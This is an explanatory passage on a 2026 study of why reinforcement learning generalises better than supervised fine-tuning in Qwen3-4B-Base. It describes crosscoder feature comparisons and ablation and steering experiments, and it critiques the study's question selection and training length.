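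Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, looked for the cause inside the models. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics with SFT and with RL, using the same dataset. On SciQ, a science quiz, the score fell from 78.5% to 51.8% after SFT and rose to 89.5% after RL. To compare the networks, they used a sparse crosscoder, a tool that describes the activations of several models with one shared list of features. For each feature, they measured how much it belonged to the trained model rather than the original:

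$$\frac{\lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert}{\lVert W_{\text{original}}\rVert + \lVert W_{\text{trained}}\rVert}$$

Each $W$ contains the weights the tool uses to rebuild that model's activations from the feature. A value of 0.5 means the two models share the feature equally, and a value near 1 means only the trained model has it. SFT produced many features near 1, most of them early in training, and lost several of the original ones. RL changed the features less but kept changing them throughout training. This fits the idea that RL disturbs less of the original model. But the SFT models may have trained for only about one pass through the data, since the comparison used five checkpoints a fifth of a pass apart. Ren and colleagues found that SFT can look much worse after short training than later.

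Shi and colleagues also identified 50 features that were more active in the RL model than in the original model on questions from all five of their general tests. Switching these features off made the RL model fail on 14% to 46% of the questions the researchers checked, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the original model made it answer 21% to 38% of questions correctly.

These figures overstate the evidence, because the researchers had picked questions that the RL model got right and the original model got wrong. On these questions, any disturbance can only lower the RL model's score and raise the original model's. All five tests are multiple-choice, so the original model would get some questions right just by changing its answers at random. The researchers report effects in the same direction on two tests that they had not used to find the features. Still, the original model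 could improve without further training, which suggests that it already had some of the knowledge and that RL partly taught it to use what it knew.
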